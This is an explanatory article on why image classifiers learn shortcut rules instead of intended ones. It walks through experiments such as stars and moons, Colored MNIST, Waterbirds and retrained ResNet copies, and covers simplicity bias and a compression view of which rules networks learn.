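# Why an image classifier learns the question its training data answers instead of the one its designer meant

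## What does a set of labelled images ask a classifier to learn?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list: cat or dog, pneumonia or no pneumonia, tank or no tank. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. The builders collect images, label each one correctly, and run an algorithm that adjusts the parameters until the classifier reproduces the labels.

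Training a classifier on labelled images often works very well, but it has a characteristic failure. The trained network reproduces the labels, even on new pictures of the same sort, without using the intended rule, which is the one its designer had in mind, such as "say 'tank' when there is a tank in the picture". People tend to find out only when the pictures change. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) gathered many such failures under the name "shortcut learning" in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* and argued that they share one underlying problem.

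Writing the intended rule directly into the program would avoid the problem, but nobody knows how to do that for most pictures, so designers use labelled examples instead. *Image Classification with Linear Classifiers* (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2026), a lecture from Stanford's computer vision course, contrasts the task with sorting a list of numbers. A programmer can spell out the steps for sorting, but there is no obvious way to do the same for recognising a cat, which may be curled up, half hidden under a cushion or badly lit.

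### What goes into training

To a computer, a photograph is a grid of numbers. A colour picture 800 pixels wide and 600 high consists of 1.44 million whole numbers between 0 and 255, three per pixel for the amounts of red, green and blue. The label is a whole number too, say 0 for cat, 1 for car and 2 for frog.

The classifier turns the pixel values into a score for each label. In the simplest design, each score is a weighted sum, in which every pixel value is multiplied by its own parameter and the results are added together with a constant. A neural network puts several layers of such sums between the picture and the scores, with a simple non-linear step after each layer. The standard softmax formula then converts the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total of the results. In the Stanford lecture's example, a photograph of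 a cat gets scores of 3.2 for cat, 5.1 for car and −1.7 for frog. The probabilities are about 0.13, 0.87 and less than 0.01, so the classifier answers "car".

Training needs a measure of how bad that answer is, which goes by the name of a loss function. The usual one for classifiers, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. Here that is −ln 0.13, or about 2.0. Had the correct label been "car", the loss would have been only 0.14. The loss on the whole collection is the average over its N images:

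L = (1/N) × (loss on image 1 + loss on image 2 + … + loss on image N)

The parameters start at random values. For each batch of images, the algorithm works out whether a small increase in each parameter would raise or lower the loss, then moves each parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. "Training" means repeating this over many batches, and "learning a rule" means ending up with parameters that turn images into labels in one particular way.

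This training procedure rewards only agreement between the classifier's output and the whole numbers assigned to these particular images. The word "pneumonia" is only a note in the designer's files of what the number 1 stands for. If someone changed the note to "fracture", the same images and numbers would produce the same network.

### Why the test uses new images

A program can match every training label without learning anything useful. Li and colleagues give the example of a classifier that stores every training image and labels any picture it is shown with the label of the most similar stored image. It is always right on its training images because the most similar stored image is the picture itself.

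So builders hold some images back. CIFAR-10, a standard teaching collection of small pictures in ten classes, has 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this split the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on: builders can do anything with the training set, and models are ranked by their results on the test set. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes how scores on shared test sets became the dominant way to evaluate machine-learning models, so that researchers now justify a new method largely by showing that it beats the previous best score.

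The images are usually split at random, so the training and test images come from the same source, called the training distribution. This is the whole process that produced the images and their labels, described by how probable it makes each pairing of an image with a label. A test on held-out images from that source is a same-distribution test (the technical literature says "i.i.d.", for "independent and identically distributed"). It can show that a classifier has memorised its training images, but not that it relies on a peculiarity of the collection, because the held-out images share that peculiarity. If one photographer took all the pictures of cats and another took all the pictures of dogs, for example, that is true of the test images too. Lecture notes from Princeton's introductory machine-learning course warn students early on that a model's predictions are valid only for data from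 the distribution on which it was fitted.

### Stars and moons

Geirhos and colleagues built a simple case that shows the whole problem. They drew 4,000 images, each 200 pixels square, half with a star and half with a moon. They put every star at a random spot in the top right or bottom left quarter of the image, and every moon in the top left or bottom right. The stars were also larger than the moons.

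At least three rules label all 4,000 images correctly. One uses the object's shape, as people do when they look at the pictures. Another labels an image "star" when it has many white pixels. A third uses only the object's location.

The researchers trained a three-layer, fully connected network, in which every unit in a layer takes input from every unit in the layer before. After five passes through the images, it labelled all of them correctly. It also did well on new images with the stars and moons in their usual corners. But it had learned the location rule, so when the researchers tested it on 2,000 images in which either object could appear anywhere, it got 51.0 per cent right, about the same as guessing.

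Nothing in the training images marked this as a mistake. Someone who wanted to detect position could have used the same 4,000 pictures with the same 0s and 1s, and would have been pleased with the result. According to Geirhos and colleagues, which rule is the intended one depends on who is judging.

They use the example to sort rules into four sets, each inside the one before. The first contains every possible rule, including useless ones such as "answer 'star' if there is a white pixel anywhere", which calls every moon a star. The second contains the rules that fit the training images. Some of these work on no other images, such as a list of the 4,000 images and their labels. A rule overfits if it gets the training images right but new images from the same source wrong. The third set contains the rules that also pass a same-distribution test, including rules based on shape, pixel count and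 location. The fourth contains the intended rule, which still works when the images change in ways that should make no difference.

To separate the innermost set from the one around it takes a shifted test, meaning a test on examples that differ systematically from the training distribution (often called "out-of-distribution"). Which shift one picks makes a difference, as one can work out from the way the researchers drew the images:

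| Rule | Training images | New images, usual corners | New images, any position | New images, any size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Star" if any pixel is white | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| List of the training images | passes | fails | fails | fails |
| Location | passes | passes | fails | passes |
| Number of white pixels | passes | passes | passes | fails |
| Shape | passes | passes | passes | passes |

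Location and pixel count are shortcuts in this example. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in every setting where the classifier will be used. A rule that relies on a shortcut is a shortcut rule. Researchers use the term underspecification when training can return many rules that score equally on test data from the same distribution as the training data but behave differently on other data.

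In the same experiment, Geirhos and colleagues also trained a convolutional network, which slides the same small filters across the whole image and, in this case, averages their output over all positions before answering. Such a network has great difficulty using location, and it scored 100 per cent on both the training images and the images with random positions. This shows that the network did not depend on location, but not that it had learned shape. The test moved the stars and moons without changing their sizes, so a network that counted white pixels would have done just as well. Telling shape from pixel count would take a further test with the sizes mixed up. A real photograph offers far more than these three candidate features.

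### A horse and some tanks

The older name for the effect is "Clever Hans", after a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) recounts how the psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed whenever the questioner did not know the answer. Hans was picking up small cues from the questioner's posture. In the terms of the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), those cues were a shortcut.

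Computer scientists often tell a story about tanks. *Detecting Tanks* (Kaufman, 2015) tries to trace a version in which the US Army wanted a neural network that could spot camouflaged tanks. Researchers took 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone, and trained the network on half of each. It classified the other half perfectly, but the Pentagon soon returned it because it did no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. The photographs with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and those without on sunny days, and the network had learned to distinguish cloudy days from sunny ones.

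The story is almost certainly false, though it illustrates the problem well, because the weather rule fits the training photographs, passes a same-distribution test and fails on a shifted one. The writer Gwern Branwen (2011, with later additions), in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, collected dozens of tellings and found no primary source for any of them. Citations, where there are any, tend to lead back to the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and no further. Kaufman also noticed that an article Dreyfus published in 1992 with Stuart Dreyfus introduces the episode as a "legend", while Hubert Dreyfus's book of the same year tells it in nearly the same words but omits "legend".

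The tellings also contradict one another on almost everything. The tanks are American, Soviet or made of plywood. They appear on sunny days in some versions and cloudy days in others, and in one version the two rolls of film were developed differently. The date ranges from the early days of neural networks to the 1991 Gulf War. Branwen points out that the versions also disagree on what went wrong. In some, the network fails on photographs held back from the original collection, which would be overfitting. In others, it succeeds on those photographs but fails on ones from somewhere else, and only these versions describe a shortcut.

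The story most likely came from the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, who said so in a 2013 email. About fifty years earlier, at a meeting in Los Angeles, he had heard a talk on a network trained to detect tanks. He said from the audience that the picture with the tanks was obviously taken on a sunny day and the one without them on a cloudy day. He suggested that perhaps the network had only learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one, but did not report that anyone checked.

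Branwen thinks the talk described work by Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall, who built a tank recogniser for aerial photographs at the company Philco-Ford and published a paper on it in 1964. Kanal later recalled that it worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports, which would explain why no published result ever settled the question. The project's preliminary studies had also described a filtering step that removes overall brightness from an image, and a network trained on such images would have been unlikely to learn what Fredkin suspected. Some of this is guesswork, because Fredkin was recalling events from half a century earlier and the link to Kanal and Randall rests mainly on the period and the subject. But the case against the usual story does not depend on these guesses, since nobody who was there has come forward in all the years of its retelling.

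Branwen would rather people stopped telling the tank story, partly because real cases exist and are more useful to anyone trying to fix the problem. Leask, Armstrong and Gorman have since deliberately recreated the story with a network that learned to rely on brightness, but the machine-learning researcher Thomas Dietterich ran into the same problem by accident. His project needed photographs of 54 classes of insects, which were kept in vials of alcohol in boxes sorted by class. The students hired to photograph them worked through one box at a time, and bubbles in the alcohol looked different on different days. The classifier did surprisingly well, but a map of the pixels that influenced its answers showed that it was using the bubbles and ignoring the insects. Dietterich, who knew the tank story and knew that it was probably apocryphal, concluded that researchers should always randomise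 the order, even if they don't know what they are controlling for.

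## Why can the training data fail to single out the intended rule?

Whether a set of images rules out a shortcut like the bubbles in Dietterich's photographs depends on which classifier would get the lowest possible loss. For cross-entropy, or log loss, we can work out exactly which classifier that is.

### Which classifier has the lowest loss?

Suppose the same blurred X-ray could turn up many times in the training distribution, and that nine doctors in ten label it "pneumonia". The pixels are the same every time, so the classifier has to give pneumonia the same probability every time. Call that probability q, and call the share of pneumonia labels p, here 0.9. The average loss on this image is

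−p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

The slope of this expression as q changes is −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero only when q = p. When p = 0.9, an output of 0.9 gives an average loss of 0.33, compared with 0.47 for an output of 0.99 and 0.69 for 0.5. The classifier with the lowest loss is therefore the one whose outputs match the probability of each label given the image. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the general result that the best classifier under cross-entropy is a conditional expectation, which equals the probability of label 1 when the labels are 0 and 1.

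The loss over the whole training distribution weights each image by how often the distribution produces it:

expected loss = sum over all images x of P(x) × (average loss on x)

If the distribution never produces an image, P(x) is zero and the image drops out of the sum, so a classifier can give any answer on it without changing its expected loss. In the experiment by Geirhos and colleagues, a star in the top left corner had zero probability in this sense. Arjovsky and colleagues conclude more generally that, without prior knowledge, there is no reason to expect a classifier to work on images outside the range its training sources can produce.

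In real training, a photograph almost never occurs twice, so nobody can read off p for a single picture, and the network has to rely on features that many pictures share. A shortcut may predict the label exactly as well as the intended feature, better, or slightly worse, and each case poses a different problem.

### When the shortcut and the intended feature always agree

Arjovsky and colleagues describe a classifier for cows and camels whose builders photographed most of the cows in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts. In an extreme version with 1,000 photographs, every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. One rule could label the photographs by the animal and another by the ground. If both rules give the correct label a probability of 0.99, both have a loss of −ln 0.99, or about 0.01, on every photograph.

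The two rules give different predictions for a photograph of a cow on a beach. The animal rule still has a loss of 0.01, while the ground rule gives "cow" a probability of only 0.01 and has a loss of 4.6. But this distribution never produces a cow on a beach, so the 4.6 never enters the average. The two rules would still have exactly the same average loss on a million more photographs from the same source, or on a test set drawn from the same distribution.

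Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, use a similar example, with cars in cities and birds in natural surroundings. They define an "underspecification gap" as the difference between the information in a dataset and the information needed to do the task as desired. Here the missing information is that the label refers to the object and not the background. A designer could try to supply this for every task at once by building networks that always prefer shape to colour and texture, but the right preference depends on the task. Teney and colleagues point out that the opposite preference would make sense for recognising traffic signs or for marking out regions in medical images.

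### When the shortcut predicts the label better

A shortcut can also predict the training labels better than the intended feature does. Arjovsky and colleagues built an example, Colored MNIST, from MNIST, a standard collection of small grey images of handwritten digits. They gave the digits 0 to 4 a provisional label of 0 and the digits 5 to 9 a provisional label of 1, then flipped each label with a probability of 25 per cent to produce the final label. They coloured the images red for a final label of 1 and green for 0, with random exceptions. The exceptions made up 20 per cent of one training set and 10 per cent of another. In the test set they made up 90 per cent, which reversed the link between colour and label.

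The flipped labels prevent any rule based on shape alone from being right more than 75 per cent of the time on average. A rule based on colour alone is right 85 per cent of the time if the two training sets are the same size. Colour also helps to show which labels were flipped, because the researchers chose it after flipping them. An image whose colour doesn't fit its shape has probably had its label flipped.

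The best rule for the training distribution therefore combines the two. When shape and colour point to the same label, that label has a probability of 0.94. When they conflict, the label that goes with the colour has a probability of 0.65. The best rule always answers by colour and uses shape only to adjust its confidence. These figures follow from the way the researchers made the images:

| Rule | Accuracy in training | Loss in training | Accuracy on the test set |
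|---|---|---|---|
| Shape only | 75% | 0.56 | 75% |
| Colour only | 85% | 0.42 | 10% |
| Best combination of shape and colour | 85% | 0.35 | 10% |

Arjovsky and colleagues trained a network in the ordinary way, and it scored 87.4 per cent on the training images but 17.1 per cent on the test images, far worse than guessing. No rule could average more than 85 per cent on new images from the same source as the training images, so the network must have memorised some of the training images. Following colour every time would have given a test score of 10 per cent, so the network did not always follow colour. When the researchers trained a network on grey versions of the images, it scored 73.5 per cent in training and 73.0 per cent on the test, close to the limit for shape.

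More data or a better training algorithm would not have fixed this, because a network that reached the lowest possible loss would have classified every image by colour.

The one clue that colour is unreliable is that it matches the label in 80 per cent of one training set and 90 per cent of the other, while the link between shape and label is the same in both. Ordinary training loses this clue because it pools the two sets and minimises the average error. Arjovsky and colleagues note that dataset builders often discard such information before training begins. The original handwritten digits came from different writers under different conditions, but the makers of MNIST shuffled them so that the training and test sets would have similar mixes of writers.

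The same paper gives a numerical example of why shortcuts can be so strong. A quantity X₁ helps cause Y, which in turn causes X₂. The random variation between X₁ and Y has a variance of 10, and the variation between Y and X₂ has a variance of 1. The best linear prediction of Y from both gives X₁ a weight of 1/11 and X₂ a weight of 10/11, because X₂ tracks Y more closely. Setting X₂ by hand then ruins the prediction, because changing X₂ does not change its cause, Y.

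A label error rate of 25 per cent is far higher than one would expect in a carefully labelled dataset, and without those errors shape would have been the better predictor. But a shortcut can add information even when every label is right. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, cite a skin-lesion classifier that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they thought were cancerous. The doctors may have known things about the patients that the photographs don't show. If so, the most accurate rule for those photographs would have to use the ink, but the marks would be missing if the classifier examined patients before a doctor did.

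### When the intended rule is only slightly better

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made a set of pictures called Waterbirds in which the intended rule does fit the training data best. They cut birds out of photographs that came with an exact outline of each bird, and pasted them onto new backgrounds. They labelled seabirds (such as albatrosses, gulls and puffins) and waterfowl (such as mallards and grebes) as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. The water backgrounds were oceans and lakes, and the land backgrounds were bamboo and broadleaf forests.

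In the 4,795 training images, 95 per cent of the waterbirds are on water and 95 per cent of the landbirds are on land. Only 56 images show a waterbird on land. The split implies about 1,060 waterbirds on water, 3,500 landbirds on land and 180 landbirds on water.

A rule that uses only the background gets about 240 of these images wrong. Even with the best possible probabilities, its loss cannot fall below about 0.17, whereas a rule that recognises the birds can bring the loss close to zero. The training data therefore distinguish the intended rule from one that uses only the background. But a network with many parameters can also bring the training loss close to zero by using the background and memorising the 240 or so exceptions. It then fails on new birds against the wrong background.

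The researchers started with a widely used convolutional network, ResNet-50, that had already been trained on ordinary photographs, and trained it for 300 passes through Waterbirds. It labelled every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land. On new images, its average accuracy was 97.3 per cent, but its worst-group accuracy, the lowest of its accuracies on the four groups, was 60.0 per cent.

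A test set with the same mix of images as the training set would barely have revealed the problem. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2 per cent of that mix, so a classifier could get every one of them wrong and lose only 1.2 points of accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues used a test set with equal numbers of each kind of bird on land and water, so that they could measure accuracy on the rare groups properly. They then weighted the average to match the training images, which makes the 97.3 per cent an estimate of accuracy on a test set with the training mix.

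After a single pass through the training images, average accuracy on new images was 93.8 per cent, but worst-group accuracy was 6.7 per cent. This fits the idea that the network first learns to use the background and only later learns the exceptions, some of them one by one, though the experiment did not show how it handled them. The fully trained network fitted the training images perfectly in all four groups, so its trouble with the rare groups was a failure to generalise to new images.

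More images from the same source should help here, unlike in the cow and camel example. Memorising exceptions doesn't help a network classify new ones, so with unlimited data only a rule that recognises the birds would have the lowest loss. But a large collection is not enough if exceptions are still a tiny share of it. Sagawa and colleagues also trained a network to tell blond from dark hair in 162,770 photographs of celebrities, of which only 1,387 showed blond men. Average accuracy on new photographs was 94.8 per cent, but worst-group accuracy was 41.1 per cent.

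### The same training, run fifty times

If several rules have the same or nearly the same loss, something other than the loss has to determine which one the network learns. D'Amour and colleagues tested this by training the same networks repeatedly and changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting values of new parameters.

D'Amour and colleagues define underspecification, the condition in which training can return many equally good rules, as a property of the whole "pipeline" that turns data into a classifier. Their simplest example comes from epidemics. In a standard model, the number of infections at first grows at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the rate at which each infected person infects others and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts can be used to estimate this growth rate, but not β and D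 separately. A β of 0.2 with a D of 10 days gives a growth rate of 0.1 per day, and so does a β of 0.6 with a D of 2 days, so both pairs fit the early data equally well. But the model predicts that 15 per cent of the population would be infected at the peak with the first pair, and 1.5 per cent with the second. D'Amour and colleagues found that the forecast depended on the value of D at which the fitting algorithm happened to start.

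They contrast underspecification with structural failure. A failure is structural if the intended rule cannot get the best score on test data from the same distribution as the training data, as in Colored MNIST. It is due to underspecification if the intended rule would score as well as any other but the pipeline returns a different one, as can happen with the cows and camels. Retraining the network several times can help to tell them apart, because every copy should end up with the same defect if relying on the shortcut minimises the loss, whereas the copies may differ if several rules are tied.

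For the main test on photographs, the researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They also took BiT, a larger network already trained on about 300 million other images, and finished training 30 copies of it on ImageNet. These 30 copies differed only in the seed and in how the researchers set the starting values for the final stage.

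They then gave both sets of networks two kinds of shifted test. ImageNet-C consists of the ordinary ImageNet test images with artificial damage, here at the highest level. ObjectNet consists of new photographs of everyday objects in varied settings and positions. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets, both in percentage points:

| Test | 50 copies of ResNet-50 | 30 copies of BiT |
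|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet test | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated images | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The copies of ResNet-50 score almost the same on the ordinary test, but their scores vary more than twenty times as much on pixelated images. A builder could not have used the ordinary test to pick the sturdier copies in advance, because D'Amour and colleagues found no clear correlation between a copy's score on that test and its score on any of the damaged sets. Two copies of ResNet-50 also gave different answers on 16 per cent of the ordinary test images and 51 per cent of the ObjectNet images. Copies of BiT, a bigger network trained on far more data, disagreed less often, on 6 and 25 per cent of the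 images respectively.

However, the differences between copies are much smaller than the drop they all share. Pixelation lowers ResNet-50's average accuracy from 75.9 to 19.7 per cent, and a copy two standard deviations above the average would still score only about 25 per cent, so the choice of seed explains little of the drop. The rest may not be structural, because fifty networks of the same design could all learn the same shortcut rule even when the intended rule would score just as well. Neural networks have a simplicity bias, a tendency towards rules that are simple to compute, and changing the seed does not remove it. Similar copies therefore don't rule out underspecification, although differences between copies are good evidence of it. D'Amour and colleagues describe their method as conservative, since a handful of seeds produces only some of the rules that fit the training data.

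The researchers found the same pattern in a medical system that detects diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, in retinal photographs from the United States and India. They trained ten copies that differed only in the random starting values for the last stage of training, then tested them on 287 images from a type of camera not represented in the training data. They scored each copy on how well it ranked diseased eyes above healthy ones. The copies' scores varied more on these images than on the 3,712 images of the standard test. In a statistical test, the probability of so large a difference arising by chance was about 7 in 1,000.

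They also compared the calibration of two of the copies, meaning how well each copy's stated probabilities matched how often the disease was present. Calibration was nearly identical on each of the four familiar cameras but clearly different on the new one. A hospital relying on the standard test could not have distinguished the two copies before buying one.

### Looking for the other rules on purpose

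Changing the random seed finds different rules only by chance. Teney and colleagues searched for them by training several networks at once on the same data, with a penalty for relying on the same features. For each training image, they computed how a slight change to each part of the input would change each network's output. The penalty grew when two networks responded to the same changes. A second penalty discouraged responses to changes that natural images don't contain, such as alterations to isolated pixels. Without it, two networks could have differed only in how they responded to such changes and still given the same answer on every real image.

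On a task of answering questions about pictures, this method produced three networks that gave identical answers on most of the training and held-out examples but relied on different parts of the image. This shows more directly than varying random seeds that several quite different rules can fit the same dataset. Teney and colleagues conclude that, without further assumptions, a builder cannot use a same-distribution test to determine which of several networks will work best on shifted images. Their method finds candidates, but the builder still has to choose among them using knowledge of the task or a separate set of shifted examples.

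### Two networks and 250 X-ray patterns

A recent materials science study gives an example of such outside knowledge. Redad Mehdi and colleagues at Case Western Reserve University published it in *Communications Materials* on 19 October 2026, and Radar Digital's *AI uses noise to analyze X-rays accurately, study indicates* describes the work. The networks had to estimate how much of a titanium alloy, Ti–6Al–4V, was in each of two crystalline forms, alpha and beta, from an X-ray diffraction pattern, which is an image of how X-rays scatter from the metal. The physical signal consists of Bragg reflections, the bright features whose positions and strengths depend on how the atoms are arranged.

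The team compared a network trained on the everyday photographs in ImageNet with one trained on ImageNet and then on simulated diffraction patterns. Both then received the same final training on 250 patterns from real experiments, and both did well on conventional tests. But robustness tests and maps of which parts of the image mattered to each network showed that the first relied on background texture and pixel noise, while the second relied mainly on the Bragg reflections.

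The same problem arises here, although the task is to estimate a proportion rather than choose a label. Both rules were consistent with the 250 real patterns and the conventional test. The network that used the physical signal learned to do so with information it had acquired beforehand, which was not in those patterns. In a simulation, the researcher controls what varies between images and can make the crystal structure predict the answer when the background does not. Comparing two networks cannot show how reliably this works, and a map of important pixels shows where a network is sensitive but not what it computes from those pixels.

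## Which of the rules that fit does a neural network learn, and why?

D'Amour and colleagues trained fifty copies of ResNet-50 with different random seeds, yet all fifty did badly on pixelated images. Something the copies had in common must have favoured some rules over others. Researchers call this inductive bias, meaning everything besides the data that makes a learner prefer one rule that fits over another. It includes the network's design, the loss function and the training algorithm.

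The best-known inductive bias of neural networks is simplicity bias, a tendency to learn simple rules. A network with millions of parameters could memorise its training images, and many researchers think this bias is why it usually does well on new images from the same source. But when a shortcut is simpler than the intended feature, the same bias makes the network more likely to learn the shortcut.

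### Counting straight pieces

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces that the boundary between the two labels needs to reach the best accuracy possible with that feature. With only one input, each example is a point on a line, and each piece of the boundary is a cut in that line. If every 1 is to the right of zero and every 0 is to the left, one cut separates them. If the line has five stretches whose labels alternate, separating them takes four cuts.

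The researchers generated examples with 50 coordinates. A rule based on the first coordinate needed one straight piece and a rule based on any of the other 49 needed four, but each of these rules could predict the label perfectly. To find out which coordinates a trained network used, they shuffled one coordinate's values among the test examples, which broke the link between that coordinate and the labels. If the network then did no better than chance, it depended on that coordinate, and if even its scores stayed the same, it ignored the coordinate.

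Shuffling the simple coordinate reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, while shuffling all 49 complex ones together made no difference. The result was the same with 249 complex coordinates and one simple one. When the researchers removed the simple coordinate, networks trained on the same number of examples used the complex ones and got everything right, so the complex coordinates were not too hard to learn.

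Shah and colleagues repeated the test with images that stack a handwritten digit from MNIST on a small photograph of a vehicle from CIFAR-10. One label goes with a zero above a car, the other with a one above a truck. Nobody can count straight pieces for a photograph, but telling a zero from a one is clearly easier than telling a car from a truck. They trained four convolutional networks, including ResNet-50, on 50,000 of these images. Swapping the vehicles among the test images barely changed the networks' scores, but swapping the digits scrambled them. The networks had learned to read the digit and ignore the vehicle.

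These networks lost no accuracy by ignoring the vehicles, because the digits gave the right answer every time. The vehicles were also slightly less reliable in practice, because a network trained on them alone reached 95.4 per cent accuracy.

A further experiment, on generated coordinates rather than images, showed that networks can rely on the simple feature even when it predicts the label less well than the complex ones. The researchers moved 10 per cent of the examples into a narrow band around zero, where the simple coordinate gives no information about the label, so any rule based on that coordinate could be at most 95 per cent accurate. The complex coordinates, which now needed six straight pieces each, still predicted the label perfectly. Fully connected networks with one or two hidden layers scored between 94.0 and 94.9 per cent on new examples, but about 50 per cent once the researchers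 shuffled the simple coordinate, which showed that the networks had relied on it alone. This happened even though the researchers had tried many training settings and kept the best. Averaging the answers of several networks did not help, since each network still used only the simplest feature.

### Paying for a rule in bits

Counting straight pieces ranks features by simplicity, but it doesn't show how much accuracy a network will give up for a simpler rule. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) measures both simplicity and accuracy in bits.

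Imagine two people who have the same pictures, though only one of them has the labels and wants to send them to the other in as short a message as possible. The sender can describe a rule first, and then send whatever extra information the receiver needs to recover the labels from the rule's predictions. For N labels, the length of the message is

total bits = bits to describe the rule + N × (average bits per label, given the rule)

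If the rule gives the correct label a probability of q, encoding that label takes −log₂ q bits. This is the cross-entropy loss with a different logarithm base, so the second term is the ordinary training loss and the first adds a penalty for the rule's complexity. The hypothesis is that neural networks behave as if they were minimising the sum of the two terms, even though the training algorithm never computes it.

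For example, suppose a shortcut rule takes 200 bits to describe and the intended rule takes 2,000. The two labels are equally common, the intended rule is always right, and the shortcut is right 95 per cent of the time. The shortcut rule then wastes, on each label, an average of

−0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.286 bits

The intended rule costs 1,800 bits more to describe, so it wins once 0.286 × N is greater than 1,800, which happens above about 6,300 examples. The sender could also skip the rule and send each label separately at a cost of one bit, which corresponds to memorising the training set. The table gives the total cost in bits:

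| Examples | No rule | Shortcut rule | Intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 229 | 2,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 486 | 2,000 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 1,632 | 2,000 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 3,064 | 2,000 |

Memorising takes the fewest bits up to about 280 examples, then the shortcut rule does, and finally the intended rule. The point of the second switch depends heavily on how accurate the shortcut is. A shortcut that is right 99 per cent of the time needs only 0.081 extra bits per label, so the intended rule takes fewer bits only after about 22,300 examples. If the shortcut is right 100 per cent of the time, the intended rule never takes fewer bits. In the extreme version of the cow and camel example, the two rules have the same loss, so description length would decide between them however many photographs the builders collected.

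The waste depends on where a rule's errors fall as well as how many it makes. The spoiled coordinate in Shah and colleagues' experiment was also right 95 per cent of the time, but all its errors fell in one narrow band. A network can be certain outside the band and undecided inside it, which wastes one bit on a tenth of the labels, or 0.1 bits per label. With the same description lengths as before, the complex rule would need about 18,000 examples, instead of 6,300, to become preferable to the simple one. This may be why the networks relied on the simple coordinate even though they had enough examples to learn the complex ones when trained on them alone.

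The 200 and 2,000 bits in the example are invented. To estimate real values, Marty and colleagues trained networks on growing sets of images in which only one feature predicted the label. They added up the extra loss each network had on new images before it fully learned the feature. By this measure, a rule is simple if a network can learn it from few examples.

How hard a rule is to learn therefore depends on the network. Pretraining on other images could make the intended rule easier to learn, because the network would already have part of what it needs. Measuring difficulty this way also makes the theory somewhat circular, since it predicts what networks learn from how quickly they learn it. But the theory also predicts the number of examples at which a network will switch from one feature to another, and that prediction could turn out to be wrong.

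### When more data favours the wrong rule

Marty and colleagues tested this prediction on coloured handwritten digits, using small fully connected networks that classified each digit as below 5 or not. In the first experiment, the digit's shape always indicated the correct label, and its colour indicated it 75 per cent of the time. Networks trained on few images relied on colour, and those trained on more images relied on shape, as the theory predicts when the shortcut is simple and the intended rule is more accurate.

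In the second experiment, the intended rule was no longer the most accurate one. The researchers flipped 15 per cent of the labels, which limited shape to 85 per cent accuracy. Half the images used one colour for each label and the other half swapped the colours, so colour alone gave no information about the label. But every image also had one of 100 pixel patterns down its right-hand edge, with 50 patterns used for each colour scheme. A network that memorised which scheme all 100 patterns went with could then use the colour to get every label right.

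Memorising the patterns takes many examples, so with a moderate amount of data the networks relied mainly on shape. With more data, they switched to the patterns. The earlier arithmetic applies here too. If the shape rule is right 85 per cent of the time, correcting its errors takes about 0.61 bits per label. If the shape rule takes 2,000 bits to describe and the pattern rule takes 20,000 but makes no errors, the pattern rule needs fewer bits in total above about 29,500 examples.

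There can therefore be two thresholds in the number of training images. Below the first, the network uses a simple shortcut, and above the second, it uses complex cues specific to the settings where the images were made. It would learn the intended rule only between the two, so collecting more images from the same sources could make the classifier worse. Colored MNIST has no such middle range, because colour is both simpler than shape and a better guide to the label.

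The researchers then varied how reliable the features were and how many patterns there were. The switch to shape came earlier when colour was less reliable, and the switch away from shape came later when there were more patterns. Across all these versions, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. The theory predicts sudden switches, but real networks switched gradually and used both features for a while.

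The evidence is limited to toy images and small networks, because estimating each description length requires training many networks from scratch. The theory also compares rules that use separate features, but a photograph contains many features that each predict the label to some extent, and a network may combine them.

### Features that are easy to extract

A network may learn one feature from fewer examples than another for several reasons. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it from the input).

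They generated examples from two hidden numbers, one for the intended feature and one for the shortcut, and spread each across 100 inputs. They could make the shortcut more available by multiplying its contribution to the inputs, without changing how well it predicted the label. Even the best possible classifier may rely somewhat on a shortcut, so they measured how much more each network relied on it than that classifier would.

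When both features were right 90 per cent of the time, the networks relied more on the amplified one. They could still rely more on a shortcut that was right only 85 per cent of the time if the researchers amplified it 64 times. The bias towards the amplified feature grew with the number of layers and was small in networks without non-linear steps between layers.

Hermann and colleagues also derived a formula for very wide networks with one hidden layer, using several approximations. Let a be the amplification of a feature, and let μ be the distance from the midpoint between the two labels to the average of either label, in standard deviations. The network is more sensitive to feature 1 than to feature 2 when

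a₁μ₁ > a₂μ₂

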